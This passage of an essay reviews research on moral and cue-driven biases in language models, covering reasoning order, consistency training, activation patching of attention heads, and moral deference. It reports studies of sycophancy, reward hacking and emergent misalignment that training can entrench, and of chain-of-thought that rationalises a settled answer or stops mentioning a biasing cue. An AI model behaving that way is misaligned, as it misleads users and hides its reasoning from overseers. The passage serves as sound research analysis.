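Lee and colleagues attribute their results to when a model commits to an answer. If it works out what matters morally before choosing "yes" or "no", it can apply the same principle to both versions of a dilemma and answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, as consistency requires. If it chooses first, its reasoning may only rationalise the choice. For example, a model unsure about a hard case might begin with "no" because it seems safe, and then find reasons for it.

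One of their examples shows how reasoning can help. A doctor's colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B answered immediately, it said "no" both to reporting the colleague and to withdrawing a report that was about to be submitted. When it reasoned step by step, it considered the patients' need for the medicine in both versions. It declined to report the colleague in the first and withdrew the report in the second, so the patients kept their medicine either way.

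The two successful prompts put reasoning first and the two unsuccessful ones put an answer first, which fits this explanation. But the prompts also contained different instructions about what to consider. No one has yet compared prompts that differ only in order. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva came closest by moving the explanation ahead of the verdict, but they did not test whether the changed verdicts were less biased.

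Rationalisation also cannot easily explain why omission bias rose. The baseline models also committed to an answer immediately, and their omission bias rate was 30 percent. If the models had used reasoning only to defend their first answer, the rate should have stayed near 30 percent, but it rose to 40 and 57 percent. A consistent pair of answers contains one "yes", so it can become omission bias only if that "yes" changes to a "no".

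Doubt may be a better explanation for the increase. A model that has just argued against its own answer, or imagined the situation reversed, may become less certain and choose to do nothing. Researchers could test this by comparing the tentative answers with the final ones. Many changes from "yes" to "no" would suggest doubt, while answers that were mostly "no" from the start and stayed that way would suggest early commitment.

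The explanation also relies heavily on moral principles, but the evidence for their role is modest. Lee and colleagues searched the step-by-step reasoning for language about principles such as duty or fairness. They found it in 61 percent of the pairs that became consistent and 45 percent of those that kept their omission bias, but also in 62 percent of those that switched to action bias. Principled language was therefore associated with changing the answer, whether or not the change was an improvement. Llama 3.1 8B became far more biased when it had to state a principle first.

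Thinking modes put all the reasoning before the answer, yet Madur and Kraishan found that they had only small or unreliable effects. One possible explanation is that a model can be committed to an answer before it writes anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested a small thinking model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 moral anecdotes and measured how much each step of its chain of thought changed the likely outcome. When the prompt contained a cue, usually no step made a significant difference, which suggests that the cue had often settled the answer before the reasoning began.

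If models often settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning, a developer cannot fix this just by asking for the reasoning first. Reading the reasoning would not reveal the problem either, since an argument written to support a settled answer can look like one that led to it. Consistency training may make the problem even harder to detect, because it can teach a model to stop mentioning the cue that biased its answer.

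The commitment explanation is therefore plausible for the prompts that reduced omission bias, but it has little direct support. A better test would give each model the same instructions in two orders. In the first, the model would state a principle and then answer. In the second, it would answer, state a principle and then answer again. "Yes" should be the answer that leaves things as they are in half of the questions, and researchers should report action bias and consistency alongside omission bias. If the first order produced more consistent answers across many models, the timing of the commitment would be the likely cause.

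## Does training remove a bias or only suppress it?

A model that no longer follows the remark "I think the answer is B" may have lost its tendency to side with users, or it may only have learned to disregard that kind of remark in that kind of prompt. If the test prompts resemble the training prompts, the scores look the same either way. Gonen and Goldberg found that debiased word embeddings kept most of their old associations, which gives some reason to suspect that training only suppresses the bias.

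### Removal, suppression and cue selectivity

Training has removed a bias if the model passes four tests:

- The shift in judgment does not appear with triggers that the training left out.
- It does not appear when the trigger moves to another place in the prompt.
- It does not return when developers later train the model for another purpose.
- The parts of the model that carried the trigger's influence to the answer no longer do so.

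If the shift shrinks under the conditions of training but the model fails some of these tests, the training has only suppressed the bias.

A model that ignored everything users said would pass all four tests and still give bad advice. So we also need cue selectivity, which means ignoring a cue when it misleads and using it when it is informative. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis shouldn't drop it because the patient guesses something else, but one who is unsure may be right to take the guess seriously.

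### Moving the cue

Gupta and colleagues compared four kinds of consistency training on the same data: Chua's method, activation training, rate matching and attention matching. Attention matching trains the model's attention heads to attend to the question in the same way with and without the cue. Attention heads are small components in each layer that pick out earlier words and pass on information from them.

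The researchers trained two small models from 2024, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt opened with a user's suggested answer. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. Several of the others failed narrowly.

The table shows what percentage of the effect of wrong cues each method removed. A negative number means that the effect grew.

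| Model and method | Cue before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | At the end | Five new kinds of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Chua's method | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 | 23 |
| Gemma, activation training | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 | 48 |
| Llama, Chua's method | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 | 0 |
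| Llama, activation training | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| Llama, attention matching | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Llama, rate matching | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 | 55 |

Every method worked well when the cue was in the same position as in training, but most did little when it came after the answer options. Late cues had a stronger effect before training, but this doesn't explain the difference. Among cues that had been about equally strong, Gupta and colleagues found that activation training on Llama removed 82 percent of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17 percent when it came after them.

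Rate matching on Llama is the main exception. The results on Gemma look similar, but partly because the trained model favours D, which it chose for 54 percent of questions even without a cue. This preference makes the model appear to resist cues that point to other answers. Under a stricter count, rate matching on Gemma removed only 18 percent of the effect just after the options and 10 percent at the end.

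Training reduced bias less for new kinds of cue than for the trained cue, and sometimes made bias from new cues worse. After training with Chua's method, an argument for a wrong option misled Llama on 74 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer, up from 51 percent.

The results for later training are less clear. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 2,000 harmless instructions with answers. Afterwards, the trained cue misled the rate-matched Llama 19 percent of the time, up from 4 percent. But the original Llama's rate also rose, from 56 to 70 percent. Once they subtracted the original model's rise, no method had clearly lost any of its effect. Harmless fine-tuning seems to make these models more suggestible in general rather than undo the consistency training.

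### Correct cues lose their influence too

To test cue selectivity, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They then added a cue that named either the right answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer before and after training when the cue came before the options.

| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
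|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua's method | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Activation training | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention matching | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. Even before training, the models followed correct cues only slightly more often than wrong ones, and none of the methods made them more selective.

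The training data help explain this. The cue pointed to the right answer in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, or 20 percent, which is below the 25 percent expected from a random pick among four options, so it made sense for the model to learn to ignore the cue. Even when the cue was right, Chua's method often trained the model to contradict it, because the model's own answer to the clean prompt was often wrong.

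Gupta and colleagues tried to fix Chua's method by using the answer key. They kept the model's correct answers as targets, replaced wrong ones when the cue was right, and dropped the rest. Correct cues then kept more of their influence, but so did wrong ones. An experiment they cite by Qian Wang and others may be more promising. It used cues that were right half the time and rewarded the model only for correct answers, and the trained models continued to do well when the cue was right. But this method needs an answer key, which contested moral dilemmas don't have.

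### Tracing the cue inside the model

The fourth test of removal requires looking inside the model, which researchers can do with activation patching. Suppose a model answers C to a question but switches to B when the user suggests B. The experimenter runs the model on the prompt without the suggestion and saves the activations of a few attention heads at the point where the answer begins. The experimenter then runs the model on the prompt with the suggestion, replacing those heads' activations with the saved ones. If the answer returns to C, the suggestion's influence passed through those heads.

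In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used patching to find the heads that carry cues in ordinary models. In three of the five models they examined, patching eight heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of the wrong answers caused by four kinds of cue. Patching eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent.

These heads already exist after pretraining. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat conversations. Training on harmless data can therefore bring out a latent bias, which makes relying on suppression risky.

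In their comparison of the four training methods, Gupta and colleagues patched the same kind of heads after consistency training. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that cues still caused, depending on the model and method, compared with 82 percent for Gemma and 65 percent for Llama before training. Patching random heads corrected at most 12 percent.

The training had evidently left the old route open. But the remaining errors are cases where the training failed, and most involved new kinds of cue. Patching them can't show what happens where the training succeeded. To study those cases, Gupta and colleagues copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. With activation training and attention matching, copying a single block from before the heads reproduced roughly half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the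 layers after the heads reproduced at most 8 percent. These two methods therefore seem to weaken the cue before it reaches the heads. The experiment could not test rate matching, because that method also changes other weights.

We probably shouldn't want training to dismantle the heads altogether, because good and bad suggestions influence the model through much the same mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma's attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal strength, they removed 75 percent of the errors that wrong cues had added, but also 76 percent of the accuracy that correct cues had added. The fourth test should therefore check whether the heads still carry misleading cues, not whether they still work at all. These heads play only a modest role when models answer in their own words, so moral advice may depend on other parts of the model.

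### Patching a moral bias

Researchers have used patching on one moral bias, though not together with consistency training. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli studied the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call harmful side effects more intentional than beneficial ones, in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. Other scenarios have good side effects. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the person had caused the side effect.

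| Model | Gap in ratings, pretrained version | Gap, fine-tuned version | Gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

To get the patched results, Raimondi and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the pretrained version. They describe the bias as localised in particular layers, which is a stronger conclusion than this experiment supports. Each layer uses the output of earlier layers, so the replacement discards everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to that point. The table also gives the result for the best layer, chosen after trying them all, and every prompt had the same format. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can look for a moral bias inside a model as well as in its answers.

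### Training that strengthens a flaw

Training can do worse than suppress a bias. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four flaws. Two of the methods were versions of Chua's method and activation training. In the other five, the model generated answers, then selected, checked or revised them, and was trained on the results.

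| Flaw | What a flawed model does | Runs in which the flaw decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits loopholes in how its work is graded | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | Rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance" | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 25% |

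Training reduced the spurious correlation in about half of the runs, as a method with no systematic effect would. Sycophancy usually got worse. The contrast between flaws was largest for activation training, which reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but sycophancy in only 2, and raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 19 percentage points on average.

Irpan and colleagues found that the same method reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting state. Irpan's models usually gave sound answers to clean prompts, so copying those answers helped. The deliberately sycophantic models often showed the flaw even on clean prompts, and training then spread it.

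Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens flaws that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that are stable. When they had two models of different sizes answer the same prompts, the answers differed, by a standard measure, about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But stability may depend on the model, since reward hacking increased in all ten runs with the largest models they tested, which had 70 billion weights.

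### When picking the best answer makes things worse

Some consistency methods draw several answers from the model, score them, for example by the model's own confidence, and train on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to be flawed as lower-scoring ones, picking the top answer can't make flawed answers rarer and will usually make them more common. Drawing more candidates can only strengthen this effect. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to be flawed, picking the top answer will usually make flawed answers rarer, and drawing more candidates can only strengthen that effect.

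Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one. Let *h* be the share of high-scoring answers that are flawed, *l* the share of low-scoring ones, and *k* the number of answers drawn. All *k* answers get a low score with probability 0.5ᵏ, so:

- share of chosen answers that are flawed = *h* × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) + *l* × 0.5ᵏ

If *h* is 60 percent and *l* is 20 percent, a single answer is flawed 40 percent of the time. The best of three is flawed 55 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125), and the best of ten almost 60 percent. If *h* and *l* are swapped, the best of three is flawed only 25 percent of the time.

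The proof is sound, but it explains little of the experimental results. In most cases, high-scoring answers were about as likely to be flawed as low-scoring ones. In one test on reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as training on one chosen from several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from training a model on its own output.

Sycophancy may be different. Training on the model's single most likely answer barely changed the average rate of sycophancy, while four of the five methods that chose, checked or revised answers raised it by 4 to 8 points. Choosing answers with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy in most runs, though by only 1.5 points on average. The methods also differed in how they generated their answers, which could explain some of the difference.

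### What this could mean for moral bias

Neither experiment with consistency training tested a moral bias, so the following is inference. The main danger is that this training strengthens a bias that is stable across the versions it uses. For example, a model might answer "no" 90 percent of the time when asked whether to have an injured deer put down, and also 90 percent of the time when asked whether to stop a friend who is about to do it, however each question is worded. A developer who trains for agreement among rewordings, but never pairs the two questions, could push both figures to 100 percent. The rate of omission bias, meaning "no" to both questions, would then rise from 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) to 100 percent, while the developer's measure of consistency improved.

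A model may also learn to disregard features that sometimes matter morally. For example, a man might ask whether he was wrong to sell his late father's boat, and add either "My friends all think it was fine" or "My sister had begged me to keep it." Both remarks report what somebody else thinks, but he should have considered his sister's wish. If a model learns to give less weight to any reported opinion, it will overlook that wish. The multiple-choice results suggest this could easily happen.

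The position of a trigger could matter too. In the story about caffeinated tea that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, the narrator claimed at the end to have done nothing wrong. Training only on stories that put such claims at the start might have done little to stop this one from swaying the model.

### Is suppression good enough?

Suppressing a bias may be enough for many practical purposes. If a developer knows which remarks users tend to make and where they make them, the training can cover those cases. When Gupta and colleagues placed the training cues at four different positions, Chua's method removed 93 percent of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt on Gemma, up from 18 percent. On Llama, it removed 55 percent of that effect instead of increasing it, but the share it removed at the start of the prompt fell from 72 to 38 percent.

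The negative results also come from a narrow setting. Gupta's models were tiny by current standards and had to answer with a single letter, although Chua and Imran designed their methods for models that reason before answering. Larger models might learn something more general. Rate matching on Llama suggests that a fix can depend less on position, though correct cues still lost their influence.

Africa and Mani artificially induced the flaws they studied, and their sycophancy result depended heavily on the starting model. The five methods that generate new training answers raised the sycophancy rate by 20 points on average in the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but left it unchanged in the chatbot version. The risk may therefore be lower for developers who start from a finished chatbot.

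However, this defence of suppression works best when the developer can list the triggers in advance and check the results against known answers, which is hardly possible with the long stories people tell when they ask for moral advice. Suppression also doesn't fix the lack of selectivity, which is arguably the more serious problem in ethics because so much of what users report about other people is relevant.

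### A test that would settle it

Stories about personal conflicts would be a good place to start, since they have clean prompts. One group of models would learn to give the same verdict with and without remarks like "Everyone says I did the right thing." A control group would train on the same stories and verdicts without the remarks. The researchers would write down their predictions first and then check whether:

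- the trained models also resist other kinds of pressure, such as a flattering description of the narrator
- they resist the remark at the start, in the middle and at the end of the story
- the improvement survives later fine-tuning, after subtracting the change in an untrained model
- patching the heads that carried the remark before training still corrects the remaining errors
- the verdict still changes when the added sentence matters, as with the sister's plea

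Good results on the first four points would be strong evidence that training removed the bias. The fifth would show whether the model had lost the bias or just stopped using what people say about each other.

Studying omission bias would require a further experiment with reversed defaults. Since the default can't be deleted, researchers would patch activations from one version of a dilemma into the other and see whether the favoured outcome changes. They would also need cases where acting and allowing differ morally, labelled by people who disagree about the contested ones. Computing time should not be an obstacle with small models, since Gupta and colleagues used only about 210 hours on single graphics processors for all their training and testing.

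## Does a more consistent model judge better?

Even if training stops the bias trigger from affecting the model anywhere in the prompt, and the model favours the same outcome in both versions of every paired test, its moral judgments may be no more accurate than before. Whether they are more accurate depends on which outcome the model now favours in the cases where it used to contradict itself.

### What a conflict proves

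Suppose a question has two possible outcomes, one of them right, and the bias trigger really is irrelevant. If a model favours different outcomes in the two versions of the question, exactly one of its answers is wrong. A model that does this on 30 of 100 pairs has therefore given at least 30 wrong answers out of 200, which we can work out without an answer key. The true number could be as high as 170, because the model could also be wrong twice on each of the other 70 pairs.

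Now suppose training removes all 30 conflicts and leaves the other pairs alone. The 30 pairs contain 60 answers. Writing *s* for the share of these pairs that settle on the right outcome:

- errors in the 30 pairs before training = 30
- errors in the 30 pairs after training = 60 × (1 − *s*)

After training, the model can make anywhere from 0 to 60 errors. Training reduces errors only if *s*, the share of pairs that settle correctly, is above one half. If *s* is exactly one half, the model becomes perfectly consistent but still makes 30 errors, with two in each of 15 pairs instead of one in each of 30 pairs.

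Finding a contradiction in a model's judgments tells us little about how to fix it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with each suspect's criminal record changed. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse record. We can see that something is wrong without knowing who deserves bail, but a developer could remove the contradiction either by releasing the original suspect or by detaining the one with the worse record, and the check gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

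Training is also likely to change some answers that were already consistent. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore recommends counting corrected errors and new errors separately when a method changes a model's answers. A gain of two correct answers per hundred could mean two corrections and no new errors, or twelve corrections and ten new errors. If the answers are moral advice, ten people in the second case get worse advice than before and could reasonably object.

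### Which way do conflicts settle?

Developers sometimes have good reason to expect conflicts between a model's answers to be settled correctly. If a prompt includes a user's wrong guess, for example, the developer can delete the guess and use the model's answer to the remaining prompt as the target. When two prompts differ only in which option is the default, neither is a clean version of the other, so the developer needs another way to choose between the answers.

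One popular choice is the answer the model gives most often. If the model is right with probability *p* each time it answers a question with two options, and its answers are independent, then:

- probability that the majority of three answers is right = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

This raises a *p* of 0.6 to 0.648, but lowers a *p* of 0.4 to 0.352. Taking more answers moves each figure further from 0.5. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes this problem in small models on hard science questions, where more answers only reinforce a wrong majority.

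Training can make the error permanent. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied a training method in which a model answers each question several times and is rewarded for answers that match the most frequent one. The reward makes that answer more frequent until the model almost always gives it, and on hard questions it is often wrong. When two answers start out about equally frequent, chance in the first few rounds can decide between them. In one simulation, the answer that started second won 30 percent of the time. Hwang and colleagues continued training on 1,792 questions after the model had settled on an answer, and it never switched.

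*From the Inside Out* (2026) found a similar pattern in competition mathematics. Training on the majority answer raised agreement among a model's answers much faster than training on the correct answers did. Accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its limit.

The closest evidence on moral questions comes from Kim and Flanigan (2026), *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They gave nine models moral and factual questions with two options, then added a remark, without any argument, that experts or most people favoured one option. On factual questions, strong remarks corrected 40.2 percent of wrong answers and made 31.8 percent of right ones wrong, so the models followed good suggestions somewhat more often than bad ones. On moral questions, the two rates were nearly equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 percent.

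These figures suggest that a model trained to ignore all such remarks would change its answers far less often but would be hardly any more accurate. Without any remark, the models gave the benchmark's answer to 50.3 percent of the moral questions. By a rough estimate, they would give it to about 50.1 percent if half of the remarks were helpful and half misleading, and if answers that already agreed with the remark stayed the same.

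However, random guessing would also achieve 50 percent. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, they give it no basis for telling helpful remarks from misleading ones, so we should expect it to follow both equally often. The result may therefore reflect a poor match between these models and this benchmark more than a special weakness in moral judgment. It does show that stable answers are of little value when they are no better than chance.

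### Training a model on its own moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* is the most direct test so far of whether consistency and good moral judgment improve together. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, all at Google DeepMind, reasoned that a model that argues better should also judge better. They trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, as follows:

1. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated the two competing duties in each into logical statements.
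2. A logic solver kept the 156 dilemmas in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. A man who can feed a starving child only by stealing bread, for example, cannot both feed the child and obey the law.
3. The small model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as Kantian and utilitarian ethics, and wrote eight answers for each.
4. The same model compared every pair of answers in both orders and chose the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
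5. Training made the winning answers more likely, with a penalty for length.

The model judged arguments reasonably well at the start. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with human raters 78.5 percent of the time.

The researchers then tested the model on other material. They reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas to see whether the verdict flipped. They gave it everyday requests for advice to see whether it sided with whichever party told the story and whether it accepted the user's framing of the problem. They asked it to choose the moral of a fable from five options. They also put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, chosen either at random or to discourage the fault being tested.

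| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples, no training | Four random examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Sides with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable result | no comparable result |

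Training more than halved the flips, but the model sided with narrators about as often as before, accepted users' framing more often, and did worse on fables. It also used "must" and "should" more and "because" less, and the share of indirect replies to requests for advice fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. For example, if a woman asks how to forgive her brother for stealing their mother's ring, a hesitant adviser might ask whether he knew that the ring was meant for her. A decisive adviser would accept that he stole it and explain how to forgive him, and would give the same answer if she listed her options in a different order.

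The results from worked examples support the same conclusion. Even random examples reduced flips more than training did, but they made the model accept the user's framing in 81.4 percent of cases. The chosen examples made the model side with the narrator less often, but they also led it to call 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5.

The researchers did two more training runs to check whether the result depended on details of the method. In the main run, they had applied the reward only to the model's final answers. When they also applied it to the chain of thought, the model regained 2.1 of the 3.1 points it had lost on fables, but accepted the user's framing even more often. In the other run, they replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones that a model had invented. Both runs reduced flips about as much as the main run, and the resulting models sided with the narrator more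 often than the main run's model, by 3.7 and 4.6 points.

The gain in consistency was also limited to one task. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training.

The experiment tested only one small model, with a single run of each version of the training, and no person rated the trained model's arguments. The framing figures in the table come from the small model's scoring of its own replies. By that scoring, it accepted the user's framing in 5.2 percent of replies before training, compared with 54.3 percent when a larger model did the scoring. Both sets of scores rose after training. Each fable has one official moral, and recognising it is not the same as giving good advice.

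Siding with whoever tells the story is also arguably a failure of consistency rather than accuracy, since the model favours each party to a quarrel when that party is the narrator. Part of the result, then, is that consistency under reordering did not extend to a change of narrator. The training also rewarded good arguments rather than consistent verdicts, so training that targets consistency directly might have different effects. The results are good evidence that a model can become much more consistent without judging better, but weaker evidence that greater consistency makes its judgment worse.

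### The case for consistency

Inconsistency can still be harmful. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) point out that the main moral theories all demand consistency in some form. Kantians want principles that apply to everyone, consequentialists need stable preferences between outcomes, and virtue ethicists value integrity. They asked three fairly small models to follow one theory at a time and found contradictions in up to 78 percent of the comparisons for some scenarios. They conclude that a model has to be coherent before anyone can align it with human values, because until then it has no stable values to compare with ours.

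Consistency also has practical benefits. Two people with the same problem should not get opposite advice because they worded it differently, and developers can find and correct a stable mistake more easily than one that comes and goes. Pres and colleagues add that checking whether two answers are consistent is often easier than specifying the right one, which makes consistency attractive where right answers are scarce, though they do not argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

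Consistency might also be a sign of good judgment. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models by asking for the probabilities of logically related future events. For example, the probabilities that a candidate will win and will not win should add up to 100 percent. The more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and how the researchers measured inconsistency. If something similar holds in ethics, we might prefer the more consistent of two models even when we can't check their answers.

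But the same researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts of related events by adjusting them to be more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the researchers had targeted, but they were not reliably more accurate and did not reliably pass other checks. Fluri and colleagues had already seen signs that improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious conflicts between its answers to the two fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but serious conflicts between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

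A likely explanation is that better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, so consistency is more a sign of ability than a cause of it. If so, consistency becomes a less reliable sign of ability once developers train for it. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who gave every event a 50 percent chance would pass several of their consistency checks. A very good judge can also contradict itself. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, but Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which should make no difference, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points.

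### Can a coherent set of moral views be wrong?

Moral philosophers have long debated a version of this question. Their most common method is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in 1971. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts both until they agree. If coherence is the aim of moral reasoning, training a model to be consistent may seem to improve its judgment.

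Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out Richard Brandt's classic objection that making beliefs fit together does not make them credible if there was no reason to trust them at the start. The result may be no more than a coherent fiction. Someone who starts out convinced that random killing is a duty, and refuses to give up that belief, could build a consistent moral theory around it.

Defenders reply that the objection overlooks the process. In what Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, people must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant facts from fields such as psychology. T. M. Scanlon, one of these defenders, says that we should not accept someone's conclusions just because they followed the method conscientiously. We should look at where their judgments differ from ours and ask who had the better reasons. A person who learns about order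 effects can also take them into account.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't apply to consistency training, which changes a model's weights until two answers match without testing either answer against arguments. At most, consistency training resembles narrow reflective equilibrium, which only makes a person's existing judgments consistent and which few philosophers defend. The DeepMind experiment did include arguments in the training, but the model judged them itself, so no one else could challenge a bad premise.

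Knight also describes the objection that one person's judgments and principles may fit together in several ways. Rawls accepted that there may be no unique equilibrium, and that the result may depend on a person's initial judgments and how they reflect on them. A model with 30 conflicting pairs has a simpler version of this problem. If it can settle each pair either way, it can become perfectly consistent on those pairs in 2³⁰, or about a billion, ways. If all 30 questions have right answers, only one of these ways gets them all right.

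Rawls suggested setting aside judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence. A developer could treat conflicts the same way and train the model to say it is unsure about those cases instead of forcing it to choose. Some users would then get no recommendation, but the model would not learn to present an arbitrary choice as a firm opinion. The developer would have to check that the model did not also become unsure about easy cases, as happened with the worked examples.

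### Errors that both versions share

A paired test misses errors that don't make the two answers conflict. Suppose a model gives no weight to animal suffering. Its answers leave the injured deer in pain whether the friend is waiting for permission or about to act. The model counts as frame-consistent, but both answers are wrong if animal suffering matters.

More pairs of the same kind would not help, because a score that depends only on whether answers agree cannot distinguish a model from one that favours the opposite outcome in every dilemma. When each dilemma has two options, reversing every answer does not change which pairs agree, so the frame-consistent rate stays the same. But if the original model was right 90 percent of the time, the reversed model is right 10 percent of the time.

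The same limit applies to training. If a model favours euthanasia for the deer 0 percent of the time in both versions, the loss is already zero, so neither copying one rate to the other nor averaging them changes anything. When the two rates differ slightly, training may remove the rare right answers, much as it often strengthened the stable sycophancy in Africa and Mani's models.

Reasoning before answering may make shared errors more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared 74,944 answers from the same models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The tests did not cover ethics, and the finding cannot apply to questions with only two options, where two wrong answers always match. It could apply to moral advice, which can take many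 forms. If a reasoning model gives the same recommendation for two versions of a story, that agreement may be weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

Comparing a model's answers across different cases can expose some shared errors. If a model ignores the deer's pain but recommends putting down a dying dog, the difference needs a justification, just as GPT-3.5's bail decisions do. But a model that ignores all animals' pain equally would pass this check. Finding its mistake requires information from outside the model's answers, such as an argument that animal pain matters or a set of cases on which people with different moral views agree.

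## Is a debiased model a better source to defer to?

A model with undetected errors may still be worth listening to, because the people who consult it make errors too. Experiments on the order and wording of moral cases give people a reason to distrust some of their judgments, but they can't identify which ones by introspection. If a model lacks the biases that affect them, perhaps they should adopt its view. Philosophers call it moral deference when someone adopts a moral view because another judge holds it, without working out the reasons themselves.

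The argument from self-distrust has three premises:

1. On some moral questions, a bias distorts my judgment and I can't correct it.
2. Another judge doesn't have this bias.
3. That judge is otherwise no worse than I am at answering such questions.

If all three premises are true, I should give the judge's view some weight, perhaps more than my own. Debiasing a language model is meant to make the second premise true, but it doesn't guarantee the third.

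### The case for deferring

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) describes Susan, whose friends keep playing pranks on a new girl in her class. Susan wonders whether this is bullying, but she knows that people make excuses for their friends. If she tries to correct for her loyalty, she may overdo it and condemn harmless jokes. Sliwa thinks her best option is to ask somebody who doesn't share her bias. Nobody finds it strange when a doctor asks a colleague to read a friend's X-ray for the same reason.

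Critics point to cases where deferring seems strange. Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what he should do. Sliwa replies that Sam's ignorance disturbs us, not his reliance on the friend. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that deferring seems suspicious when the other person is no better placed to judge than we are. If so, deferring should seem less suspicious when we know that a bias affects us and not our adviser.

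In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that we are sometimes morally required to defer to someone more reliable because, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise our risk of doing wrong. If I would be wrong about 30 percent of a certain kind of question and my adviser about 20 percent, ignoring the adviser exposes other people to unnecessary wrongs. Enoch still thinks deferring is odd, and traces the oddness to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment. A person who comforts a grieving neighbour normally responds to the neighbour's grief rather than to the bare fact that comforting is right.

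### What deference leaves out

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues that we should want to understand why an act is right, not just know that it is. Someone who understands this can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also reach the right conclusion from the reasons, find the reasons when told the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. If Susan is told that pranks on a girl are bullying, and accepts this without understanding why, she may not recognise the problem when her friends start leaving the girl out of parties.

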